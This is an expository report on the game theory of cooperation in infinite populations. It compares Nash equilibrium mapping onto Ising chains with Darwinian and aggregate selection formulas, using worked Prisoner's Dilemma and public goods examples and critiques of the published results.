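# Cooperation among infinitely many players: Nash equilibrium mapping compared with Darwinian selection

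## What does it mean for infinitely many players to face a cooperation game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A cooperation game, or social dilemma, is one where a group would do well if its members cooperated, but each member has some reason not to. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose between cooperating and defecting, and standard theory predicts that both defect. Most populations that biologists and economists study have far more than two members, many of whom cooperate. Since 2017, a few biologists and physicists have tried to calculate how much cooperation to expect as the number of players grows without bound, using mathematics that physicists developed for magnets. Their rival formulas agree for some games and differ for others.

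Sarkar and Benjamin (2018), in *Emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit*, calculate that some fraction of an infinite population cooperates, even when we might expect everybody to defect because both players do in the two-player game. (The "thermodynamic limit" is the physicists' name for what a model predicts as the number of players grows without bound.) *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games* (Adami and Hintze, 2017) starts from biology, where cooperators are common even though evolution acts on short-term benefits, which leaves them open to cheats. People in experiments also often cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, although the theory predicts defection in every round, as Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

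Biologists already have several explanations for cooperation in nature, such as kinship and repeated dealings between the same individuals. The magnet-based formulas leave all of these out, so they address a somewhat different puzzle. Benjamin and Tah (2024), in *Game susceptibility, Correlation and Payoff capacity as a measure of Cooperative behaviour*, describe their setting as one-shot, meaning that players choose once, with no earlier or later rounds to consider. They chose it partly for convenience, since exact solutions for repeated games with infinitely many players are rare. Such a formula could at most show that some cooperation survives without the usual explanations.

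### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

Suppose two people each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the row player's payoffs. The game is symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the other player's payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | a = 3 | b = 0 |
| **Defect** | c = 5 | d = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection does better in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy.

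A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because in every other outcome somebody is cooperating and would gain by stopping. Galam and Walliser (2009) note in *Ising model versus normal form game* that the definition implies players in an equilibrium will stay there, but does not explain how they reach one.

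The Pareto optimum, by contrast, concerns the group. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since mutual cooperation would raise both players from 1 to 3. Sarkar and Benjamin call mutual cooperation the Pareto optimal choice, which is the usual shorthand. On the exact definition, the two lopsided outcomes are also Pareto optimal, because any other outcome would leave the player who gets 5 worse off. The dilemma is that mutual defection, the only outcome that is not Pareto optimal, is also the only Nash equilibrium.

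### The other games

Three more games recur in this literature. In the table below, a is still the payoff to the first strategy against itself, b to the first against the second, c to the second against the first, and d to the second against itself. The last two columns show what a player gains by using the first strategy instead of the second, for each choice the opponent can make.

| Game (first strategy / second strategy) | a | b | c | d | Gain if opponent plays first strategy (a − c) | Gain if opponent plays second strategy (b − d) |
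|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Hawk–Dove (Hawk / Dove) | −w | v | −v | 0 | v − w | v |
| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Two-player public goods (provide / free ride) | 2r | r − K/2 | r + K/2 | 0 | r − K/2 | r − K/2 |

**Hawk–Dove** appears here in the form also called Chicken. Two players contest a prize v. A Hawk fights and a Dove backs down. Two Hawks injure each other, and each loses w, which is larger than v. Dove, the cooperative strategy, is the second strategy in this game. The best reply to a Hawk is Dove and the best reply to a Dove is Hawk, so in two equilibria the players choose opposite strategies. In a third equilibrium, each player randomizes, choosing Hawk with probability v/w. With v = 1 and w = 4, that probability is one quarter, and both strategies earn −1/4.

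Biologists usually write the table differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two Doves share a resource of value V, and two Hawks get (V − C)/2 each, where C is the cost of injury. This is the same game, because substituting v = V/2 and w = C/2 into the Chicken form and adding V/2 to every payoff gives the biologists' table.

In **the stag hunt**, by contrast, each player wants to match the other. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter joins in with a probability above three quarters.

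In the **two-player public goods game**, each player either provides, by paying K into a pot, or free rides, by paying nothing. The pot is multiplied, and the players split the result equally whether or not they paid. Benjamin and Sarkar (2018), in *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit*, write the payoffs in terms of a reward r, which is half of what each player nets when both provide. If K = 4 and the multiplier is 1.5, two providers create 12, receive 6 each and net 2, so r = 1. A lone provider creates 6, receives 3 and nets −1, while the free rider gets 3. Free riding is dominant when r is below K/2, which means a multiplier below 2. Above that point, providing is dominant and there is no dilemma.

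In this game, unlike the other three, the gain from providing doesn't depend on what the other player does. It is always r − K/2. Adami and Hintze use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that shares this feature, in which a cooperator gives up K to give the other player a benefit B (so a = B − K, b = −K, c = B and d = 0). Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by K against any opponent, whereas in the numerical Prisoner's Dilemma above it lowers it by 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. This difference determines whether the rival formulas agree.

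Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, sort such games by two motives for defecting. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the worry about being exploited by a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Chicken has only greed, because a player facing a defector does better to cooperate, and the stag hunt has only fear. In a large population, the stable outcomes of evolution are therefore no cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, some but too little in Chicken, and either everybody or nobody cooperating in the stag hunt.

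### Two kinds of infinite population

All these tables describe meetings between two players. Applying them to an infinite population requires specifying who meets whom, and there are two common ways to do this.

In a well-mixed population, anyone may meet anyone, so the chance of meeting a cooperator equals the share of cooperators in the population, x. Expected payoffs therefore depend only on x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a cooperator expects 3x from a meeting and a defector expects 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The defector expects 1 + x more than the cooperator, whatever the value of x.

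In an endless chain, each player has one neighbour on the left and one on the right, and makes a single choice that applies to both games. Adami and Hintze use a finite chain and join the last player to the first to form a ring. If the ring is very long, the join does not affect the result.

In a chain, players' earnings depend on how cooperators and defectors are arranged as well as on the share of cooperators. If half of the players cooperate and the two types alternate, every cooperator earns 0 per meeting and every defector earns 5. If each type forms one long block, cooperators away from the borders earn 3 per meeting and defectors earn 1. In a well-mixed population with the same share, cooperators would expect 1.5 and defectors 3. Cooperators on a chain can therefore earn more on average than defectors, even though each cooperator would earn more by defecting. Whether that helps cooperation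 depends on whether players respond to their own prospects or to the success of others.

In Hawk–Dove, changing only who meets whom can change even the equilibria. With v = 1 and w = 4, a well-mixed population is in equilibrium when a quarter of its members play Hawk. Suppose instead that the players form a chain and each settles on one strategy. A player between two Doves does better as a Hawk, while a player with at least one Hawk neighbour does better as a Dove. With one neighbour of each kind, for example, Dove earns −1 in total and Hawk earns −3. In equilibrium, therefore, Hawks are never adjacent, and either one or two Doves separate each Hawk from the next, so the share of Hawks must lie between a third and a half.

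A formula for the chain therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other large populations, and a well-mixed model can give a different answer without being wrong.

Population size alone does not produce cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, either on the chain or in the well-mixed case. A cooperator on the chain who switches to defection gains 2 for each cooperating neighbour and 1 for each defecting one, so defection is dominant, as it is in the well-mixed case. If every player always picks the better strategy, the share of cooperators is zero whether there are two players or infinitely many. Any cooperators in the limit must come from another assumption about how players choose.

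### Noise and payoff sensitivity

The other assumption in the magnet-based models is noise, which means that players are more likely to choose the better strategy but do not always choose it. The payoff sensitivity, β, sets how strongly payoffs influence their choices. At β = 0, payoffs have no influence and choices are random. As β grows, choices follow payoffs more closely, and for very large β almost no noise remains.

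The meaning of β in a real population is less settled. Benjamin and Sarkar treat it as a pure number that controls the randomness of strategic choices. Adami and Hintze treat it as the strength of natural selection, which they contrast with sources of randomness such as mutation and genetic drift (chance differences in survival in a finite population). Drift is hard to justify in an infinite well-mixed population, because these differences average out. It is easier to justify on a chain, where each player interacts with only two others, however long the chain is.

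Because β always multiplies payoffs in the formulas, only the product matters, and doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. A statement such as "at β = 5 a tenth of the players cooperate" is therefore meaningless without the scale of the payoffs. At β = 0, half of the population cooperates in any game because every player is in effect tossing a coin. Some cooperation at a moderate β may be left over from this randomness, so a positive share of cooperators is not by itself evidence that cooperation is advantageous.

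### Game magnetization

The literature measures cooperation by the game magnetization, m: the share of players using the first strategy minus the share using the second. It runs from −1, where everybody uses the second strategy, to +1, where everybody uses the first. Because the two shares add up to 1, the share using the first strategy is

(1 + m)/2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, m = −0.9 means that 5% of players cooperate, and m = 0 means that half do. In Hawk–Dove, the first strategy is Hawk, so a positive m means that fewer than half of the players cooperate.

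The measure does not depend on arrangement. The alternating chain and the chain of two blocks both have m = 0, even though players earn different payoffs in the two chains.

### The chain of magnets

The name comes from the Ising model, a simple picture of a magnet that Wilhelm Lenz formulated in 1920 and Ernst Ising solved for a chain in 1925 (Mullick and Sen, 2025, *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*). The chain consists of tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up or down. The coupling between neighbours and an outside field determine its energy. Neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way if the coupling is positive, or opposite ways if it is negative. The field lowers the energy of every spin that points in its direction.

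Heat keeps the magnets from settling into the arrangement with the lowest energy. Every arrangement is possible, with a probability proportional to its Boltzmann weight, which is the exponential of −β times its energy. In physics β is the inverse of temperature, so a hot chain has a low β. If two arrangements differ in energy by one unit, they are equally likely at β = 0, but the one with lower energy is about 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 148 times as likely at β = 5. The magnetization is the share of magnets pointing up minus the share pointing down, averaged over all arrangements with these weights. For the chain, it has an exact formula.

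In the game version, each magnet is a player, up and down are the two strategies, and high payoff replaces low energy. A positive coupling resembles the stag hunt, where players want to match, and a negative one resembles Hawk–Dove, where they want to differ. The public goods game corresponds to having no coupling, only a field that favours providing or free riding.

Ising found that his chain has no abrupt change of phase at any temperature above zero. So in a game on such a chain, the share of cooperators must shift smoothly as payoffs change, provided there is some noise. Papers on these games generally use "phase transition" more loosely, to mean the point where m passes through zero and the majority switches between cooperation and defection.

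The chain of magnets is hard to translate into a game, however, because it has one total energy, on which the weights depend. A game has a separate payoff for each player, and what is good for one may be bad for another. Galam and Walliser remark that the total energy has no counterpart in game theory, because the theory defines no collective payoff. Szabó and Fáth similarly note that physicists typically look for the maximum or minimum of a single function, whereas a game has about as many functions to maximize as it has players. They make an exception for potential games, in which a single function of all the players' choices changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player alone switches. Putting Boltzmann weights on a game therefore requires deciding what will serve as its energy, and the rival formulas come from different decisions.

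### The candidate answers

In Nash equilibrium mapping, the first method to test, Benjamin, Sarkar and their co-authors turn the two-player game into an Ising chain. They choose the coupling and field to fit the payoffs and take the chain's magnetization as the forecast. The second method, Darwinian selection, is a calculation by Adami and Hintze that weights the possible states of one player and its neighbours by that player's payoff alone. They also tried weighting whole populations by total payoff, which is now called aggregate selection. Older papers, such as *Nash equilibrium mapping vs Hamiltonian dynamics vs Darwinian evolution* (2021), call aggregate selection "Hamiltonian dynamics" and Darwinian selection "Darwinian evolution". Benjamin and Tah changed the names because the calculations concern one-shot games and contain neither dynamics nor evolution.

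After presenting both formulas, this report examines the games on which they give different results, and then agent-based simulations, which are computer models that update many individual players one at a time by a fixed rule. Benjamin and Tah judge the formulas by how well they match such a simulation, so the simulation's rule needs as much scrutiny as the formulas do. The report then asks whether the mapping's forecast is a Nash equilibrium in any strict sense, which involves logit response, a rule for noisy individual choice. It next covers two other accounts of how strategies spread: replicator dynamics, the standard equation of selection in a well-mixed population, and imitation between neighbours. Punishment, repetition and joint decisions come last because they change the game.

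## How does Nash equilibrium mapping predict the share of cooperators?

Galam and Walliser matched each player's payoff to the energy of an individual magnet, or spin, although a game has no total energy. They did this for two players and two spins at zero temperature, which means without noise, and left noise and larger numbers of players for later research. Sarkar and Benjamin addressed both by extending the match to an infinite chain of spins and using the chain's magnetization to predict the share of cooperators.

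### From payoffs to a coupling and a field

Let s₁ and s₂ stand for the two players' choices, with +1 for the first strategy and −1 for the second. In a two-spin Ising system with coupling J and field h, the energy of the first spin is −J·s₁·s₂ − h·s₁. Since low energy corresponds to high payoff, the matching payoff is J·s₁·s₂ + h·s₁. Galam and Walliser call the resulting table an Ising game:

| | Other player: +1 | Other player: −1 |
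|---|---|---|
| **Player: +1** | J + h | −J + h |
| **Player: −1** | −J − h | J − h |

The two entries in each column are equal and opposite. Most payoff tables don't have this property. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, for example, the first column contains 3 and 5.

Adding a constant to a column solves the problem without changing anybody's best reply. Suppose players received a bonus of 10 whenever their opponent cooperated. The first column would then contain 13 and 15, and defecting would still gain 2. The bonus depends only on what the opponent does, so it gives a player no reason to switch. The same is true if the opponent's choice is uncertain. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability y, the advantage of cooperating is

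(a − c)y + (b − d)(1 − y),

and any constant added to both a and c, or to both b and d, cancels out. Sarkar and Benjamin prove the point more formally. They construct a function that shifts each player's probabilities towards the better strategy, so that its fixed points, where nothing shifts, are the Nash equilibria. Payoffs enter the function only through differences like the one above, so the adjusted game has the same equilibria as the original.

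The right constant for each column is minus its average, which is −(a + c)/2 for the first and −(b + d)/2 for the second. In the example these are −4 and −0.5, and the adjusted table is:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| **Defect** | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Comparing the top rows of the two tables gives J + h = −1 and −J + h = −0.5. Adding these equations gives h = −0.75, and subtracting the second from the first gives J = −0.25. The same steps with letters give

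J = (a − b − c + d)/4 and h = (a + b − c − d)/4.

Here h is negative because defection is the better choice on average. J is negative because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperating neighbour but only by 1 against a defecting one.

Galam and Walliser sorted all two-player, two-strategy games into 15 patterns of best replies and found an Ising game for every pattern. But the Ising game may not have the same Pareto optima as the original game. In the adjusted table above, two defectors get 0.5 each and two cooperators get −1 each, so mutual cooperation is no longer better for the pair and the dilemma disappears.

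To restore it, Galam and Walliser add a term k·s₂ to the first player's payoff, with k = (a − b + c − d)/4. They call the term "altruistic" because it depends only on the other player's choice. In the example, k = 1.75, so a player who cooperates instead of defecting raises the other's payoff by 3.5 on average. They also show that no single energy function can produce this term for both players. *Thermodynamic susceptibility as a measure of cooperative behavior in social dilemmas* (Benjamin and Dash, 2019) leaves it out for that reason.

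The forecast therefore does not depend on how much cooperation benefits others. In Adami and Hintze's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator loses K and the other player gains B, the formulas give J = 0 and h = −K/2, so the forecast share of cooperators is the same whether B is slightly larger than K or a thousand times larger.

### From two players to an endless chain

Galam and Walliser warned that games and magnets diverge further when there are more than two players. A magnet's energy is usually a sum over pairs, but a player's payoff may depend on everybody's choices in any way at all. The chain avoids this difficulty by assuming that players interact only in neighbouring pairs. *Quantum Nash equilibrium in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), which extends the mapping to quantum games, justifies the step by treating the two-site table as a part of the N-site model. The J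 and h of the two-player game then serve for the whole chain, whose energy is

−J × (sum of sᵢ·sᵢ₊₁ over all neighbouring pairs) − h × (sum of sᵢ over all players).

This step doubles the weight of the coupling J relative to the field h, compared with the original game. In the two-player table, each player has one partner, and the payoff contains one J term and one h term. On the chain, each player has two neighbours and therefore two J terms, but still only one h term. If players played the original game with both neighbours, the h term would count twice as well. The change has no effect when J is zero, but it has a large effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

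The next step is to average the magnetization over every possible arrangement of the chain, using the Boltzmann weights. A hundred players can form about 10³⁰ arrangements, too many to list, so physicists use the transfer matrix method, which computes the sum one player at a time.

The weight of an arrangement is the exponential of a sum, so it equals a product with one factor for each neighbouring pair. (Each player belongs to two pairs, so half of the player's field term goes into each.) There are only four possible factors. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, at β = 1, they are:

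| | Next player cooperates | Next player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This player cooperates** | exp(β(J + h)) = 0.37 | exp(−βJ) = 1.28 |
| **This player defects** | exp(−βJ) = 1.28 | exp(β(J − h)) = 1.65 |

This table is the transfer matrix. In a row of three players where the two outer ones defect, the weight is 1.28 × 1.28, or about 1.65, if the middle player cooperates, and 1.65 × 1.65, or about 2.72, if the middle player defects. The two weights add up to 4.37. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives a new table with this total in the bottom right corner and the totals for the other choices of the outer players in the other three corners. Each further multiplication adds another player to the row, and N multiplications go round a ring of N players.

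Repeated multiplication by a matrix is simple because of its eigenvalues. For certain pairs of numbers, multiplying by the matrix just scales both numbers by the same factor, and that factor is an eigenvalue. A two-by-two matrix of this kind has two of them, here 2.44 and −0.43, and the total weight of a ring of N players is

2.44ᴺ + (−0.43)ᴺ.

With ten players, the second term is already less than a ten-millionth of the first. In the infinite-player limit only the larger eigenvalue matters. Its general formula, which Benjamin and Dash derive in detail, is

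λ = exp(βJ) × [cosh(βh) + sqrt(sinh²(βh) + exp(−4βJ))],

where sinh(x) is half the difference between exp(x) and exp(−x), and cosh(x) is half their sum.

The magnetization follows from the way the total weight responds to the field. A slight increase in h raises the weight of arrangements with many cooperators and lowers the weight of those with many defectors. The proportional change in the total therefore depends on the average number of cooperators minus defectors. In symbols, m is the derivative of ln λ with respect to h, divided by β, which works out as

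m = sinh(βh) / sqrt(sinh²(βh) + exp(−4βJ)).

This is the mapping's forecast for any symmetric game with two strategies.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

With d = 1 and β = 1, the numerator is sinh(−0.75) = −0.82. The denominator is √(sinh²(−0.75) + exp(1)) = √(0.68 + 2.72) = 1.84. This gives m = −0.45, so the share of cooperators, (1 + m)/2, is about 28%. The next table shows the same calculation for a lower payoff from mutual defection and for a higher payoff sensitivity.

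| Payoff for mutual defection | J | h | Cooperators at β = 1 | Cooperators at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 28% | 7% |
| d = 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.625 | 35% | 37% |

Defectors are the majority in every case. m always has the same sign as h, and h is negative in any Prisoner's Dilemma because a < c and b < d.

Sarkar and Benjamin report that lowering d from 1 to 0.5 raises the number of cooperators by 30%. The formula gives a rise of 30 percentage points at β = 5, but only 7 points at β = 1. They also put the share of cooperators near d = 0.5 at 35% regardless of β. This is roughly right between β = 1 and β = 5, but at β = 0 the share is 50%. The revised version of their paper, *The emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit* (Benjamin and Sarkar, 2018), gives 25% at β = 1, although its formula still gives 35%.

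A lower d should help cooperation a little, since cooperating against a defector then lowers the player's payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, but that cannot account for 37% cooperation at β = 5. Against a defector, a player choosing between payoffs of 0 and 0.5 with Boltzmann weights would cooperate with a probability of only about 8%. Against a cooperator, the probability would be far lower, because defecting yields 2 more than cooperating.

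The extra cooperation comes from the double weight of the coupling. For a player between two defectors, the chain assigns cooperation an advantage of 2h − 4J. With d = 0.5 this is +0.25, even though in the game itself the player would lose 0.5 to each neighbour by cooperating. With d = 1 it is −0.5, and cooperation remains the worse choice. Lowering d therefore takes the chain from a state where it penalizes isolated cooperators to one where it favours them. (What this implies when noise vanishes bears on whether the forecast is a Nash equilibrium at all.)

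Cooperators in this forecast are rarely neighbours. The probability that a cooperator's right-hand neighbour also cooperates is the top left entry of the transfer matrix divided by the larger eigenvalue. For d = 1 and β = 1 it is 0.37/2.44, or 15%, compared with 28% for the population as a whole. For d = 0.5 and β = 5 it is below 0.1%, so nearly all of the 37% who cooperate stand between two defectors and earn nothing. The correlation between players also shrinks with distance. In Benjamin and Tah's formula, it is multiplied at each step along the chain by the ratio of the two eigenvalues. For d = 1 and β = 1 that ratio is −0.17, so little correlation remains after two or three players.

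The forecasts for the other payoffs are odder still. Benjamin and Sarkar conclude that the cooperating minority grows when the reward for mutual cooperation, a, rises or when the temptation to defect, c, falls. Around the standard payoffs their formula gives the opposite result:

| Change from a = 3, b = 0, c = 5, d = 1 | Cooperators at β = 1 | Cooperators at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 28% | 7% |
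| Reward a raised to 4 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Temptation c raised to 6 | 30% | 28% |

Benjamin and Dash found the same effect when they calculated the susceptibilities, which are the rates at which m changes with each payoff. The susceptibility to temptation is positive in the cases they plot, so more temptation means more cooperation. The susceptibility to reward is negative when noise is low and can become positive when noise is higher. Raising the temptation c only makes defection against a cooperator more profitable, so it gives no player a new reason to cooperate. It also makes J more negative, and on the chain, where J has double weight, this favours alternating cooperators and defectors. The result is therefore better evidence of a fault in the mapping than of a discovery about how players behave, which is how Benjamin and Dash present it.

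### The public goods game

The two-player public goods game is free of this problem. The gain from providing is always r − K/2, so J = 0 and h = (2r − K)/4. The formula for m then reduces to

m = tanh(β(2r − K)/4),

where tanh is sinh divided by cosh. The share of providers is 1/(1 + exp(−β(r − K/2))). Without a coupling, each player's choice is independent of everybody else's, and the endless chain is just a collection of separate noisy decisions. With K = 4, the forecast shares are:

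| Reward r | Gain from providing | Providers at β = 1 | Providers at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% | 8% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 99.3% |

The majority changes from free riding to providing at r = K/2, where providing becomes the dominant strategy in the two-player game. In their paper on this game, Benjamin and Sarkar point out that a higher cost moves this crossing point to a higher reward, while the payoff sensitivity β does not affect it. If K rises from 4 to 6, the crossing moves from r = 2 to r = 3. β determines only how steeply the share of cooperators climbs. They also say that lowering β from 5 to 1 turns almost a quarter of the population into cooperators when r is below 2, and the first row of the table shows a change of about that size.

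### Why the change of majority is not a phase transition

Benjamin and Sarkar call the crossing at r = K/2 a phase transition only in the loose sense. The strict sense requires a jump in the magnetization m or an infinite susceptibility. Benjamin and Dash apply the strict test to a quantum Prisoner's Dilemma and decline to call a change of majority there a phase transition, because m does not jump and the susceptibility stays finite.

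The public goods game also fails the test. At its steepest point, the slope of m against r is β/2, which is finite for any finite β. The share of providers climbs from 10% to 90% as r increases by about 0.9 at β = 5, or by about 0.09 at β = 50. Physicists call such a smooth change a crossover. The curve steepens as β grows, but it becomes a step only in the limit of no noise.

Coupling between neighbours does not alter this conclusion. Suppose that J is positive, so that players want to match, and that a long stretch of the chain is cooperating. If everybody to the right of some point switches to defection, only the pair at the boundary stops matching. The loss from such a break is the same however long the chain is, but a longer chain has more places where breaks can occur. An endless chain with any noise has infinitely many breaks, so matching alone can't hold the whole population to one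 strategy. The term exp(−4βJ) in the formula for m represents this effect. It never reaches zero, so the curve stays smooth.

The share of cooperators changes smoothly in the chain, but not in every infinite population. *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game* (Hiura, Koike and Kanazawa, 2026) studies a game in which players want to match each other and respond to the average of the whole population instead of two neighbours. As the temperature falls, the game's equilibria go through a true phase transition from disorder to order. A break between two blocks now mismatches many pairs of players instead of one, because everybody is in effect a neighbour of everybody else.

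### Where the cooperating minority comes from

Benjamin and Sarkar argue that although both players defect in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a "finite minority of cooperators" remains in an infinite population. They make the same argument about the public goods game, where a minority still provides when r is below K/2.

The comparison is unfair because it includes noise for the infinite population but not for the two-player game. If two players follow the same Boltzmann weights, with the J and h of the Prisoner's Dilemma at d = 1 and β = 1, each cooperates with a probability of 29%, compared with 28% in the infinite chain. In the public goods game, the number of players doesn't affect the share of providers. With K = 4, r = 1 and β = 1, the share is 27% for two, ten or infinitely many players.

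Noise guarantees some cooperators at any finite β, but their share can shrink as β rises and noise falls. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with d = 1, the share falls from 28% at β = 1 to 7% at β = 5 and 0.7% at β = 10. In the public goods game with r = 1, it falls from 27% to 0.7% and then to less than 0.01% at the same values of β. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with d = 0.5, however, the share rises from 37% at β = 5 to 43% at β = 10, because the double weight of the coupling adds to the effect of noise.

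## How does the Darwinian selection calculation work?

Adami and Hintze wanted a formula for the point at which an evolving population switches from defection to cooperation. Earlier simulations had shown that the winning strategy often depends on a single number, such as the multiplier in a public goods game, and changes abruptly when that number passes a critical value. Finding the critical value usually required a simulation, because exact solutions are rare for populations that are finite, not well mixed or subject to frequent mutation. Physicists had already solved comparable problems for magnets, and Adami and Hintze borrowed their methods.

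Adami and Hintze regarded chance as an unavoidable part of evolution. They pointed out that a gene that raises an organism's reproductive rate by 10% has only a 20% chance of being present in later generations. Boltzmann weights account for chance by making high payoffs more likely, but not certain, to win. They based the weights first on the payoff of the whole population and then on the payoff of one player. They expected only the one-player version to match evolution, because in their view evolution favours the fitness of an individual within a population, not the fitness of the population.

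### The three-player public goods game

Their main example is a public goods game on a ring, where each player forms a group with the neighbours on either side. A cooperator pays 1 into a pot and a defector pays nothing. The pot grows by a factor of g, and each player receives a third of it. If k of a player's two neighbours cooperate, the player gets

g(k + 1)/3 − 1 by cooperating, and gk/3 by defecting.

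A cooperator contributes 1 and gets back g/3, so cooperating changes a player's payoff by g/3 − 1 compared with defecting, whatever the neighbours do. Cooperation is dominant when the multiplier g exceeds the group size of 3, which is the known threshold for this game, and defection is dominant when g is below 3.

Each unit in the pot becomes g units, so a contribution raises the group's total payoff when g exceeds 1. The players face a dilemma when g is between 1 and 3, because everybody would gain if all contributed but each player does better by keeping the money.

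### Aggregate selection: everybody's payoff counts

Aggregate selection gives every arrangement of the ring a weight equal to the exponential of β times the total payoff. Suppose one player switches from defecting to cooperating. The player pays 1, and the payoffs of the player and both neighbours each rise by g/3. The total therefore changes by

3 × g/3 − 1 = g − 1.

Since this change is the same whatever the other players are doing, the total payoff is simply g − 1 times the number of cooperators. The weight of an arrangement is a product with a factor of exp(β(g − 1)) for each cooperator and 1 for each defector. Players in this calculation are thus independent of each other, and the magnetization is

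m = tanh(β(g − 1)/2).

The majority switches to cooperation at g = 1, where the group begins to gain, rather than at g = 3. At g = 2 and β = 5, the formula predicts that 99% of players cooperate, although doing so loses each of them a third of a unit. Adami and Hintze concluded that weighting by the total removes the dilemma, as one would expect if evolution selected whole groups.

The same weighting works for two-player games on a ring if each player collects a payoff from the game with the right-hand neighbour. Benjamin and Tah give the result as m = tanh(β(a − d)/2) for games in which a + d = b + c. In these games, the gain from cooperating doesn't depend on the neighbour's choice, and the total payoff is a for each cooperator plus d for each defector.

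The transfer matrix method gives an exact formula for every payoff table, although Benjamin and Tah say that any other game would need a numerical calculation. It is the mapping's formula for m with the same coupling J, but with (a − d)/2 in place of the field h. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, this gives 79% cooperators at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The new field is half the difference between what each player earns in a population of cooperators, which is 3, and in a population of defectors, which is 1. It does not depend on a player's own gain from defecting.

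### Darwinian selection: one player's payoff counts

For the other version, Adami and Hintze keep only the payoff of one player, called the focal player. The focal player and two neighbours can form eight arrangements. The table shows their weights for g = 2 and β = 1.

| Cooperating neighbours | Arrangements of neighbours | Payoff for cooperating | Weight | Payoff for defecting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
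| 0 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.33 | 3.79 |

With the middle row counted twice, the weights add up to 6.23 for cooperating and 8.69 for defecting. The focal player therefore cooperates with probability 6.23/(6.23 + 8.69), or 42%.

In every row, the weight for cooperating is the weight for defecting multiplied by exp(β(g/3 − 1)), which is 0.72 here. The sum over the neighbours therefore cancels out, leaving

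m = tanh(β(g/3 − 1)/2).

This formula puts the switch at g = 3, as it should. The next table compares the two versions at β = 5.

| Multiplier g | Cooperators, Darwinian selection | Cooperators, aggregate selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 84% | over 99.9% |

The Darwinian selection calculation covers three players, not an infinite population. It applies to a ring of any length only if every player behaves as the focal player does.

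The formula, like the mapping's, gives a smooth curve for any finite β, so the switch at g = 3 does not conflict with a theorem by the physicist Léon van Hove that rules out phase transitions on a chain with short-range interactions. The theorem covers this game because interactions among three neighbours are still short-range, since a transfer matrix of finite size can describe them. Adami and Hintze describe the switch as a phase transition and argue that it can occur on a chain because the theorem does not cover a game that involves three players at a time.

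### The formula for any two-player game

Ralegankar (2018), in *Understanding Emergence of Cooperation using tools from Thermodynamics*, a student essay, wrote out the same calculation for a general two-player game. The focal player now has one neighbour, so there are four arrangements, one for each payoff in the table:

m = (e^(βa) + e^(βb) − e^(βc) − e^(βd)) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb) + e^(βc) + e^(βd)).

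In the numerical Prisoner's Dilemma at β = 1, the four weights are 20.1, 1, 148.4 and 2.7. The first two are the weights for cooperating. They add up to 21.1 out of 172.2, so 12% of players cooperate. At β = 5, the share of cooperators is below 0.01%.

The same weights also give the neighbour's probability of cooperating. The neighbour cooperates in the arrangements with payoffs a and c, whose weights make up 168.5 of the total 172.2, so this probability is 98%. Yet the neighbour is a player like any other and should cooperate 12% of the time. The discrepancy arises because the weights depend only on the focal player's payoff, which is higher when the neighbour cooperates.

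Ralegankar found that the calculation contradicts itself in the limit of no noise. As β grows and the noise vanishes, the largest payoff in the table outweighs all the others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is c, the temptation to defect, so the calculation gives every player an average payoff of c. But a player can earn c only if the neighbour cooperates, and the same calculation has everybody defecting. Ralegankar concluded that the method is faulty and that it gets the right share of cooperators in this limit by coincidence.

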